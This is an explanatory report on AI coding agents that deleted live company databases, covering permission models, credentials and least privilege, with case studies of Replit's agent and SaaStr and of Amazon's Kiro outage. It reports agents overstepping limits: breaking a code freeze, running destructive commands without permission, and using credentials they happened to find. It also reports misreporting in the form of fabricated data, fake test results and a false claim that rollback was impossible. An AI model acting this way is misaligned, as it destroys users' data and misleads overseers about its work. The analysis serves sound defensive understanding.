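# The StackGen report on AI agents that deleted company databases

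## How an AI agent comes to hold access to a live database

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit code and run commands for software developers. In 2025 and 2026, several companies lost live systems or customer data because of commands that agents ran. StackGen, a company that sells software for running cloud infrastructure, reported in August 2026 that there were at least nine such cases in public incident records, and that in all of them the agent used valid credentials and no attacker was involved.

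### The agent loop

A language model by itself returns only text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness combines the developer's request with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a note of the current folder, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model replies with either a message for the developer or a request to use a tool, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request. According to Bolin, a single request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

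The developer sets the goal and the model picks the commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

During a task, the model gets information about the company's systems only through the prompt. Unless command output or a user's message shows that a database holds real customers' data, the model can only guess. The prompt has a maximum length, and when a long session approaches it, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost, so a developer who typed "leave the live database alone" in the morning can't rely on it still being in the prompt that afternoon. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the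 harness loads at the start of every session.

### Production, staging and credentials

Software companies usually run at least two versions of their product. Production is the live version, with the systems and data customers use. Staging is a copy for testing, where mistakes should do no harm. Its database tables normally have the same names and columns as those in production. The differences are the address a program connects to and, if the company has been careful, the credential it uses.

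A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission to act. Many companies rent their databases from a cloud provider and manage them through an API, an interface through which programs send commands. A request to delete a database includes a key. The provider's software checks that the key is valid and permits deletion, then deletes the database.

Nothing in that exchange shows who sent the request. According to *Back to the Future*, a post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fixed API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity", and any person or program with a copy can use them. If a developer types a command and an agent later runs the same command with the same key, the provider receives two identical requests.

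This is more a matter of practice than of technical necessity. A company can give each agent its own identity and credentials, and NIST names existing standards that support this, including OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. Many companies have not done so. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project that would, among other things, help access systems "distinguish between agent and human identities". The project was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of it ("SI" stands for super intelligence, where the earlier paper had "AI"). Separate identities would make the logs far more useful after a loss, but they would not prevent the loss by themselves, since a provider that knew the sender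 was an agent would still delete the database if the agent's key allowed it.

### How the agent gets the credential

An agent often inherits the developer's login. When a developer starts a coding agent in a terminal, the window for typed commands, the agent works under the developer's own account. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the developer signed in to the cloud provider that morning, the login may still be stored on the machine, and the agent's commands will use it just as the developer's would. The agent can therefore get access to the database without the developer ever deciding to grant it. NIST objects to this arrangement because the agent impersonates the user and gets all of the user's access, so nobody can later show from the records which of them acted.

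Other agents are given a key on purpose. NIST observes that a long-lived API key is often the quickest way to get a trial running when an agent has to work with an outside service. The agent carries the key through every tool and network connection the job involves. The agent may exist for only ten minutes, but the key keeps working until it expires or someone cancels it.

An agent can also come across a key in a file. NIST reports that people often leave credentials in plain text in configuration files, notes and logs. Coding agents routinely search files, and the results go into the prompt. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code normally runs the commands that print and search files (`cat`, `grep`, `find`) without asking the developer, although a developer can add a rule that blocks them or requires approval. Codex has a setting that makes chosen files unreadable,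 which OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends for secrets on the developer's machine.

An agent can read a key without using it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* classifies using a credential the agent happened to find as "overeager" behaviour, meaning that the action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would have approved. Such behaviour is hard to detect because it looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic puts honest mistakes, such as treating a shared system as one used only for tests, in a separate category. Both can easily occur in the same session.

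### Scope and least privilege

The scope of a credential is the set of actions it allows and the systems it allows them on. One key might only allow reading a staging database, while another allows reading, changing and deleting everything in the company's systems. Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs.

Suppose a small online shop keeps trial orders in a table called `orders` on its staging database. Old rows in the table are making tests fail, so one evening a developer asks a coding agent to clean up the test table. The agent searches the project for database settings and finds a file with a single key and two addresses, one ending in `staging` and the other in `main`. It tries the staging address, but the connection fails because the shop switches staging off in the evening. It then uses the same key with the `main` address, which belongs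 to the live database. This works because whoever created the key gave it access to both databases. The live database also has a table called `orders`, with exactly the columns that the code uses. The agent deletes all 48,000 rows, which are the shop's real orders, and tells the developer that the test table is clean.

In this invented case, the database and the harness both worked as they should. If the key had worked only on staging, the connection to `main` would have failed, the error text would have gone into the prompt like any other output, and the orders would have survived. A read-only key would also have saved the orders, but the agent could not have done its job on staging with it.

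The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats an agent's privileges as a direct measure of its risk. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

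The rule of least privilege is hard to follow with agents. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can define least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". People value agents because they can give them a loosely worded goal, but such a goal doesn't specify which permissions the agent will need. The tools for controlling access add to the difficulty. NIST describes ordinary API keys as giving broad access with no finer divisions, and notes that even in better systems people accumulate rights that nobody revokes.

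Employees with too much access are an old problem. NIST argues that agents make it worse because they work faster than people and may try many routes to a goal, including ones their owners did not foresee. NIST also points out that an agent with strictly limited rights may still find a forgotten credential with wider ones. In the shop, a staging-only key would have been little protection if the production key had sat in the next folder.

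### Snapshots

The shop might still recover from a snapshot, a copy of a database or disk saved at one moment. Restoring a snapshot brings back the data as it stood at that moment. If the shop takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 11 p.m. that day, it loses 21 hours of orders, except any it can reconstruct from emails and payment records. A command can also delete snapshots, so an agent with a key whose scope covers that command can destroy the saved copies along with the original.

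Coding agents have their own undo function. Claude Code, for example, saves the contents of each file on the developer's machine before editing it, and the developer can restore the earlier version by pressing a key twice. Anthropic states that this function cannot reverse actions on remote systems, including databases.

### Whether the agent asks first

As one more check, the harness can show the developer the command the model has requested and wait for a yes or no before running it. This permission prompt is an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person allows it. A setting determines whether the prompt appears. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the choices in Claude Code, and OpenAI describes those in Codex.

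| Product | Setting | What happens before a command runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | The harness asks before most file edits, shell commands and network use |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the project folder run without a prompt; the harness asks about most others |
| Claude Code | Plan | The agent explores and proposes a plan, and normally edits no source files until the developer approves it |
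| Claude Code | Auto | A second model checks most actions and blocks those it rates as risky |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs without a prompt |
| Codex | Untrusted | The harness asks about any command outside a trusted set |
| Codex | On-request | Commands run inside a sandbox, and the harness asks before going beyond it |
| Codex | Never | The harness never asks |

The sandbox in Codex limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. A command with no network access cannot reach a remote database. However, Bolin notes that the sandbox covers the tool that runs typed commands but not add-on tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. A database connector may well be one of these add-ons.

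According to Anthropic, the harness enforces permission rules, while an instruction in the prompt only influences what the model tries to do. Telling an agent to stay out of production therefore does not remove its access.

Until the summer of 2026, Claude Code asked the developer for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most subscription plans would use the automated check from 14 August. Current versions start with it on every plan when a developer works in the terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic said it made the change because people had largely stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. About 43% of command-line users had written standing rules that let a programming language such as Python run without approval, and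 a Python script can do nearly anything, including connecting to a database.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate need not mean carelessness. An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence of it. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no data of their own at stake, so developers at work may well be more careful. These limitations do less to explain why refusals fell over a session, and that decline fits NIST's warning that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking.

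At the shop, a prompt would have shown the developer a command to delete a table called `orders`, at an address ending in `main` instead of `staging`, and a rested person would probably have noticed the mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production. The developer believed the agent was working on staging, so had no reason to think the advice applied.

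## What the StackGen report counted and what it found

The findings below come from a short article about the StackGen report in Channel Dive, a trade publication for companies that resell and install other firms' technology, except where noted. The article includes the main figures and some comments from a StackGen executive, but it doesn't list the nine cases, define an incident or explain how StackGen decided that AI was involved in one.

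### The figures

According to Channel Dive, StackGen analysed almost 180,000 public records and found that AI accounted for one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents. AI incidents had increased sixfold in three years. In at least nine documented cases "since last year", agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems.

Another figure given for the same analysis is "more than 109,000 incidents", which Channel Dive does not mention. Both numbers could be right. A public record is one published item, and several records may describe the same incident, so StackGen may have merged 180,000 records into 109,000 incidents. It may instead have discarded some 70,000 records as irrelevant. The difference affects the one-in-ten finding, which would mean about 11,000 if StackGen counted incidents and about 18,000 if it counted records. A count of records would also give more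 weight to failures that more people wrote about.

The meaning of "accounted for" is also unclear. The report includes results on how quickly AI providers fix incidents, which suggests that the data includes ordinary outages at those companies. A chatbot outage caused by a network fault, for example, could count as an AI incident even though no model caused it. So we can't treat the one-in-ten figure as the share of incidents that agents caused. Of the figures Channel Dive reports, only the nine cases are specifically about things agents did.

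The sixfold increase is also hard to interpret, because far fewer companies had AI in their operations in 2023, three years before the report. More use would produce more incidents even if each system became safer, and growing public interest would lead people to report more of them. To find out whether AI had become riskier to use, StackGen would have to compare the number of incidents with how much companies were using it.

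More than one in four incidents were apparently outside the affected company's control, though Channel Dive's wording is unclear. Incidents at outside vendors took roughly three times as long to fix. This is plausible, since a shop whose payment processor goes down can do little except wait. Deletions could also take longer to fix when a company rents its database, because it may need the cloud provider's help to get the data back.

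Median resolution times for AI incidents had stayed flat since 2023 in four industries: cloud infrastructure, payments, communications and AI providers. The median is the time for the middle incident when all are ranked from quickest to slowest. A few deleted databases that took days to restore would barely change it, so this finding has little bearing on the nine cases.

### Which cases could be among the nine

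Channel Dive opens its article with a coding agent that deleted a startup's database and backups in April 2026. The details match *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The case would fit StackGen's description well, but Channel Dive doesn't say that StackGen counted it.

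In August 2026, "since last year" most naturally means since January 2025, a period of about twenty months. If StackGen counted only the past year, the period would start in August 2025. The deletion by Replit's agent in July 2025 falls within the longer period but just before the shorter one. Amazon's outage in December 2025 and the PocketOS deletion fall within both.

The count also depends on what an agent has to destroy for an incident to be included. The data security company Cyera made its own count in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, whose deletion category includes dropped databases, files removed from a disk, erased code history and dismantled cloud resources. The category has 65 incidents in the report's text and 69 in its chart. Some of those probably wouldn't count as destroying a live company system. For example, an agent that wipes a developer's personal files does real damage, but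 customers may never notice.

### Accidents, attacks and escapes

The description of the nine cases as involving valid credentials and no attacker does not come from Channel Dive, whose article mentions neither point.

The condition about valid credentials excludes few deletions made through the normal interface, because almost any agent that deletes a database that way will have used a valid credential. A key the agent found in a forgotten file is as valid as one the developer gave it, so an incident can meet the condition even if nobody at the company meant the agent to have that access.

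The absence of an attacker rules out many more incidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes breaches that involved prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the agent follows them, it may use the company's valid key to do what the outsider wants. The same entry covers attackers who use agents to exploit software flaws quickly. Nobody intended the harm in the cases StackGen describes, and a company that had kept every outsider away from its agent would still have lost its data.

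Escapes from test environments are harder to separate from accidental deletions, because they may also involve no attacker, and an escaped agent may pick up working credentials. An agent that escapes gets past limits that someone set up to contain it, while an agent that deletes a database during routine work may meet no such limit, as in the invented shop. Some real cases could fall in between, for example if an agent on a routine task went looking for another key after its own was refused.

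### What StackGen sells, and its explanation

StackGen itself sells AI agents. StackGen's *The Autonomous Operations Platform*, a sales page from an unofficial copy of the company's website, has the slogan "Your Infrastructure, Run by AI Agents" and advertises 30% fewer production incidents. StackGen's *SITE RELIABILITY ENGINEER*, from the same copy, advertises a 50% reduction in MTTR, the average time it takes to resolve an incident, so flat resolution times are a problem the company offers to solve.

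StackGen also has a commercial reason to blame the way companies set up their agents rather than conclude that agents shouldn't run live systems. On 30 November 2026 it launched the Aiden World Model, a continuously updated data model that it markets as giving operations agents "the Enterprise Context They Need" (StackGen, 2026). Missing context is a real difficulty for agents, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which doesn't sell such a product, would limit them to low-risk tasks.

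The figures could still be right despite this conflict of interest. "At least nine" is a modest claim, and anyone with the list could check each case. Readers have to take the one-in-ten and sixfold figures more on trust, because they depend on how StackGen labelled many thousands of records.

Sanjeev Sharma, StackGen's vice president of customer success and field chief technology officer, compared the incidents to stories of interns who accidentally delete email databases or cause outages. He told Channel Dive that companies need "better guardrails to instruct AI on what to do", and that they wouldn't hand a 15-year-old with a learner's permit the keys to a Ferrari. He recommended stress-testing security systems, using silos and guardrails to keep agents out of one another's systems, and keeping full visibility into what AI tools can do. Sharma, who works for a vendor himself, also advised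 companies to bring in outside expertise, including from vendors.

Sharma's comparison of agents with interns is good on access. If an intern or an agent can delete the email database, someone granted too much access. His phrase about instructing AI is less convincing, because an instruction doesn't remove the agent's access. He also spoke of managing what an agent "can and can't do", which is closer to the least-privilege rule.

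## Replit's agent and the SaaStr database, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. It also hosts the finished app and its database. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a company he founded that runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin recovered the data within about a day.

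He posted about the project on X as he worked, and nearly all the evidence comes from his own posts and screenshots. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data in a post of 20 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), adding: "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

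### The app and the invented people

Lemkin was "vibe coding", which means telling an AI agent in ordinary language what to build and letting it write the code. According to *Bad vibes* (2025), he wanted to get from an idea to a commercial-grade app entirely inside Replit, without a developer. Lemkin gave himself 30 days, Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. The app was a front end (the pages and buttons that users see) for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in blogs.ua.es' *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan, and wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

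The Stack calls the app a pet project and "production" a rather grand word for it. That is a fair description of the app, which was days old. But SaaStr had collected the contact records over months, so losing them would have hurt the company even if hardly anyone was using the app yet.

The first trouble was made-up data. By day four, Gil reports, the agent was overwriting parts of the app without being asked, generating false reports and adding people who did not exist, some of them to the company's real database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin complained that it kept "covering up bugs and issues" in this way and gave him false results for a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of code. The likeliest reason is that an empty contacts page looks broken, and invented rows make it look finished.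 Developers often use dummy data too, but they know it is there.

The often-repeated figure of 4,000 invented records comes from a video in which Lemkin described a database full of fictional people. The video appears to come from a podcast episode that 20VC (2025) posted at 13:59 UTC on 17 July, and the deletion happened at the end of that day. If the video does come from that episode, the agent cannot have invented the 4,000 people to replace the deleted contacts. Gil's chronology also puts the invented people several days before the deletion, but SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) puts the deletion first.

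Lemkin said in the video that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". If the video was recorded before the deletion, he would have been talking about fake data or unrequested changes. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* later listed the eleven warnings under the code freeze.

### The deletion

In his "Day 9" post, dated 18 July, Lemkin wrote that he had got up early the day before and that the agent had rewritten the app's core pages and made them much better. "And then -- it deleted our production database." That puts the deletion late on 17 July, day 8. Some accounts give day 9, when Lemkin reported the loss, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page gives 18 July. The Register dates at least one of his posts a day later than X does, perhaps because of time zones.

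Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent said yes, named the command as `npm run db:push`, and put the loss at "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies". It said it had "panicked" when queries came back empty and had run the command without asking.

In apps built with Drizzle, a database toolkit that Replit uses, a command with that name normally compares the tables described in the code with those in the database and changes the database to match the code. If the code no longer describes a table, the tool may delete that table and its data. The command is routine during development but risky on live data. The messages Lemkin posted don't make clear how it emptied his database. Panic is only the agent's own explanation, and the PocketOS case shows more fully the problems with this kind of evidence.

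The two totals also came from the agent. SaaStr repeated them in its own account, which is some confirmation, and Masad did not dispute them. They can't include all 4,000 fictional people, who were presumably gone from the database by then or in a different one. But the agent had been writing fake entries into the real database, so a few of the 1,206 executives may also have been fictional.

### Why the freeze did not hold

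A code freeze is a period, often just before a launch, when nobody may change a product's code. Software companies can enforce one by setting the systems that store and publish their code to reject changes. A developer who forgets about the freeze then gets an error message.

Lemkin's freeze was a written instruction to the agent. According to the agent's messages, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" was in `replit.md`, a file of standing directions for the agent. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in this kind of file, but the agent still broke this one.

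The instruction "NO MORE CHANGES" failed because nothing between the model and the database enforced it. When the model requested `db:push`, the harness ran it, and the database software accepted the app's own credential. The database never received the instruction and could not have acted on it.

Even a real lock on the code might not have saved the contacts, because `db:push` can change the database without changing any code files. Lemkin also needed a lock on the data.

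He didn't know the agent could write to the live database. "I didn't give it permission or ever know it had permission," he wrote when people asked why he had allowed it. Replit had given each app a single database for both development and live customers. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that this made changes simpler but could cause problems when a developer published a new version. SaaStr took some of the blame, writing that it had never imagined development and live customers would share a database. A professional developer would probably have checked, but Replit was selling the product to non-developers.

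The shared database also made ordinary work risky. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

Lemkin had some warning that the agent might ignore the freeze. On 18 July he posted that he had been keen to get back to work despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". He tried another freeze that weekend and concluded in a post that apps like Replit have no way to enforce one. He reported that the agent broke the freeze seconds after that post.

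### The rollback

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that recovery was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version. This error could have done more harm than the deletion, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he posted on 18 July.

Replit saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the whole project, as an agent works. A rollback returns the project to a chosen checkpoint and discards everything after it. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which stated that this included "any database changes", so the correct answer was in the public documentation. Replit could reverse the change because it hosted the database as well as the code, unlike the maker of a coding agent that runs on a developer's own machine. A rollback also discards good changes, so Lemkin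 may have lost some of the day's improved pages.

Later accounts disagree about the outcome. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback and that everything was lost, and the AI Incident Database entry refers to "significant data loss". Fast Company credits Replit with recovering the data, while Gil credits Lemkin. Lemkin's post is the most direct evidence, and it is consistent with both Fast Company's account and Gil's, since he used a feature Replit had built to recover the data.

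In *Remediation*, Vanlightly uses the case to ask what agents do after a mistake, which is a different problem from preventing it. A customer who believed the agent might have started re-entering the contacts or kept working on the empty database. SaaStr wrote that the agent's false statement "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged it.

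### Whether the agent hid the deletion

The published messages give little support to the claim that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Lemkin wrote after the loss, "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it," and SaaStr's account also says the agent attempted a cover-up. But when asked directly, the agent confirmed the deletion, named the command and listed the losses. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, it also rated the damage at 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score.

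The false statement about rollback would have been a strange way to cover anything up, because it made the damage sound permanent when it wasn't. Masad said the agent made the mistake because it lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit has an obvious interest in that explanation, since missing documentation is easier to fix than an agent that lies to customers, but it is still the better one. In most coding tools, undoing a change does not restore a deleted database, so a model that knew a lot about software in general but little about Replit could easily have given this answer.

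If the agent didn't tell Lemkin about the deletion, that would be better evidence of concealment. His first reaction was a post threatening "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the database since his last session, which suggests he discovered the loss himself. If the agent emptied the tables and then reported a successful day's work, it misled him about the deletion, whatever happened inside the model. Settling this would require the messages that immediately followed `db:push`. Lemkin had them on his screen, and Replit presumably has them in its logs. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

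The agent's fake data and test results came before the deletion and had nothing to do with hiding it. They did make a broken app look as if it worked, so Lemkin had reason to feel deceived. They also show that the agent would produce false signs of success when work was going badly, which is worrying.

Lemkin also asked Claude 4 to explain the false test results, and its answer included the words "Intentional Deception" and "deliberate fabrication". He was already accusing the agent of lying, and a model can readily produce an admission to suit an accusation, so this apparent confession may not be reliable. He also had the agent write an apology email. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea in any case.

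By the following week Lemkin had softened his account. In a podcast summary SaaStr published, he put "lies" in quotation marks and described Claude as trying to satisfy the user. He said it makes an attempt on the first request, starts to cheat on the second, and makes things up by the third. He also corrected the word "lies", saying the model "speaks truthfully about facts" it has invented. This is his untested impression after ten days' use, but it is close to the view that the agent simply gave a wrong answer about rollback.

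### What Replit changed

The main change, which Masad announced on 20 July after his staff had worked through the weekend, was to give each app separate development and production databases. According to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*, the feature arrived that Monday, at first as a beta for new apps. The agent works on the development database by default, so a `db:push` during ordinary work would now damage test data rather than customers' records.

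With separate databases, a column that a developer adds to a table in development must also be added to the production table, a step the single database had avoided. Thom describes how Replit automated this step with Drizzle's migration tool, a conventional program that always produces the same result from the same input. Changes made in development can therefore still reach production, but by a narrower route, and Replit warns in its documentation that publishing some database changes takes careful planning to avoid losing data. Since December 2025 the two databases have also run on different infrastructure, with production on Neon, an outside database service.

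The protection covers the databases Replit sets up. Replit's *Development and production* tells users to check their stored secrets for database connections they added themselves, because the app may be using one of those instead. An agent working on an app connected to a company's external database could still reach live data with a single command.

Replit changed rollback less than some accounts imply. SaaStr lists the capture of database states among the improvements, but the quick-start guide had already promised it in July. Lemkin's problem was that the agent lacked this information. Replit now makes the agent search the company's documentation, so it should be able to suggest a rollback where it previously ruled one out. The agent could still get this wrong, so a customer in the same position should try the restore button before believing that the data is gone.

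The third change was a mode for planning and chat only, which Masad promised in answer to complaints about the code freeze. Replit had not yet released it when the separate databases arrived. Real Python's *Replit AI* now describes a Plan mode in which the agent drafts and revises a list of tasks before it touches any code or data, so a user can discuss the app without changing it. SaaStr objected at the time that such a mode would not enforce a freeze, and the objection still applies to anyone who wants the agent to work on one part of an app while leaving another alone. That user has to leave Plan mode for the agent to do the work, and the rule about what not to touch is then an instruction in the prompt again.

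Lemkin posted on 18 July that he would never trust Replit again, but he was back using it the next day. The SaaStr team later put three AI-built apps into production within 30 days, according to SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*.

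## Amazon's Kiro and the 13-hour outage, December 2025

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use AWS Cost Explorer to track their spending. In mid-December 2025, the tool stopped working for about 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage by deleting and rebuilding the environment it was working on, but Amazon blamed user error.

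Press accounts describe an interruption and mention no lost data, so the harm was modest. But the case is unusual because the same company made the agent, ran it, and designed the permission system that allowed the deletion.

### The Financial Times report

The story appeared late on 19 February, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. In GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes and the agent had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

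An environment is everything a service needs to run, such as its servers, network settings and configuration. Engineers often fix a faulty test environment by deleting it and building a new one, which clears out stray settings that have built up. If they do this to a live environment, customers have no service until the new one is ready. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon has not publicly explained what fault the engineers wanted fixed or why the service took 13 hours to return.

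The Stack quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The same employee called this outage and a second one "small but entirely foreseeable". Several employees said the second had also involved Amazon's AI tools.

Amazon clarified its position on the second incident over several statements. It first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", The Decoder reports. In a blog post the next day, it called the claim that a second event had hit AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The statements are consistent, but someone who read only the blog post could easily conclude that there had been no second incident.

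The unnamed employees may have been quick to blame Kiro because they resented being pushed to use it. Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use the tool every week and tracked how many did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Gizmodo reports that Amazon steered staff towards Kiro and away from outside products such as Claude Code, which many engineers would have preferred. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so it has an incentive not to blame the tool.

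### Amazon's reply

In a statement on 20 February, Amazon attributed the "brief service interruption" to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said AI was not the cause. It called the event "extremely limited", saying it affected only Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions and no computing, storage, database, AI or other services. Amazon said the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual command. It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

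Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". It said it had added them because it insists on learning from its operations, not because the event had a big impact. The statement ended by describing Correction of Error, the internal process Amazon has used to review incidents for more than two decades.

Amazon told CRN by email that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). It also told The Stack by email that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected", which made the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

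The statement's claim about scale is plausible, since most companies can go half a day without their spending charts, and the Financial Times's sources also called the outages small. But the statement calls the outage "brief" without giving its duration, and thirteen hours is longer than that word suggests.

Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the central allegation, that Kiro had deleted a production environment, as TechTarget noticed. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?*, an article from 24 February 2026, says that AWS has confirmed the deletion, but none of the AWS remarks it quotes confirms it. Amazon's silence is still fairly good evidence that the deletion happened, because the company called another claim in the same story entirely false and would have had good reason to deny the deletion too if it could.

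### The engineer's role and the missing approval

In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. Kiro worked under the role of the engineer using it, much as other coding agents work under a developer's login. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026), the agent inherited elevated permissions from its operator, and a configuration error had given it wider access than anyone intended.

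The engineer apparently didn't know this. "They thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had," an AWS spokesperson said in an interview for *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* Jason Lemkin had made a similar mistake with Replit's agent five months earlier, but he was not a developer, and Replit had set up his database for him. The Amazon engineer was a professional at the company that wrote the permission system. If someone like that can misjudge what a role allows, customers with smaller staffs probably do so often.

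Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes before they go live, Tech Newsday reports. The public accounts don't explain how the deletion bypassed this rule, but the engineer's broad role is a likely explanation. Companies usually enforce such approvals in the release system, which applies a proposed change with its own credential after colleagues approve it. This works only if the engineer's own role can't alter production. If that role can delete a live environment, the agent can send the command straight to AWS, which checks the role's permissions but not whether a colleague approved.

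Amazon's remedy fits this explanation, since the company probably wouldn't have added mandatory peer review for production access if all such access already required it. The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a "peer" or say whether the new rule covers access by an agent. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody, "AI or not", should have that much access without peer review.

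Kiro's own permission prompt was a separate approval step. Kiro asks before acting by default, so either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the setting. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests that the setting was off, or that the engineer had given broad approval in advance. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* reports that AWS would not say what Kiro asked or how the engineer replied. The article speculates that Kiro made a vague offer, such as to clean up the environment and make it faster, and got a casual yes. The missing exchange matters to the question of fault, because an engineer who read and agreed to a plain request to delete the live environment would have made a much worse mistake than one who agreed to a tidy-up.

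### Whether both accounts can be right

Amazon's claim of user error is correct if the outage would not have happened without a person's mistake, and by Amazon's account, it would not have. But "user" could mean the engineer who ran Kiro with a role that had too many permissions, or whoever configured that role, perhaps an administrator on another team. If the engineer reasonably trusted the configuration, they probably do not deserve most of the blame. Amazon was also using its own product, so the user error could be the company's fault even if it was not Kiro's.

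The Financial Times reported that the agent decided on the deletion. That is right if the engineer gave Kiro a goal, such as fixing a fault, and Kiro chose to delete the environment to reach it. If the engineer asked for a rebuild or knowingly approved one, the account is wrong, or at least misleading, because Kiro was carrying out a bad instruction as a conventional tool would. The four sources say Kiro made the choice, and Amazon could easily correct them by publishing the relevant part of the session.

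On the available evidence, both accounts are probably right, because the outage depended on both the wide role and the choice to delete. AWS would have refused the command if the role had been narrower, but even with the wide role, Cost Explorer would have stayed up if Kiro had repaired the fault without taking the environment down. Amazon's evidence about the role therefore supports "user error" but not the further claim that AI was not a cause.

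The weakest part of Amazon's case is its claim, reported by Engadget, that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error, but notes that a person didn't make this one. For the agent's involvement to be a coincidence, engineers with the same excess access would have to delete live environments about as often as agents do. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon may be able to check this in its Correction of Error reviews, but it publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, by The Stack's count.

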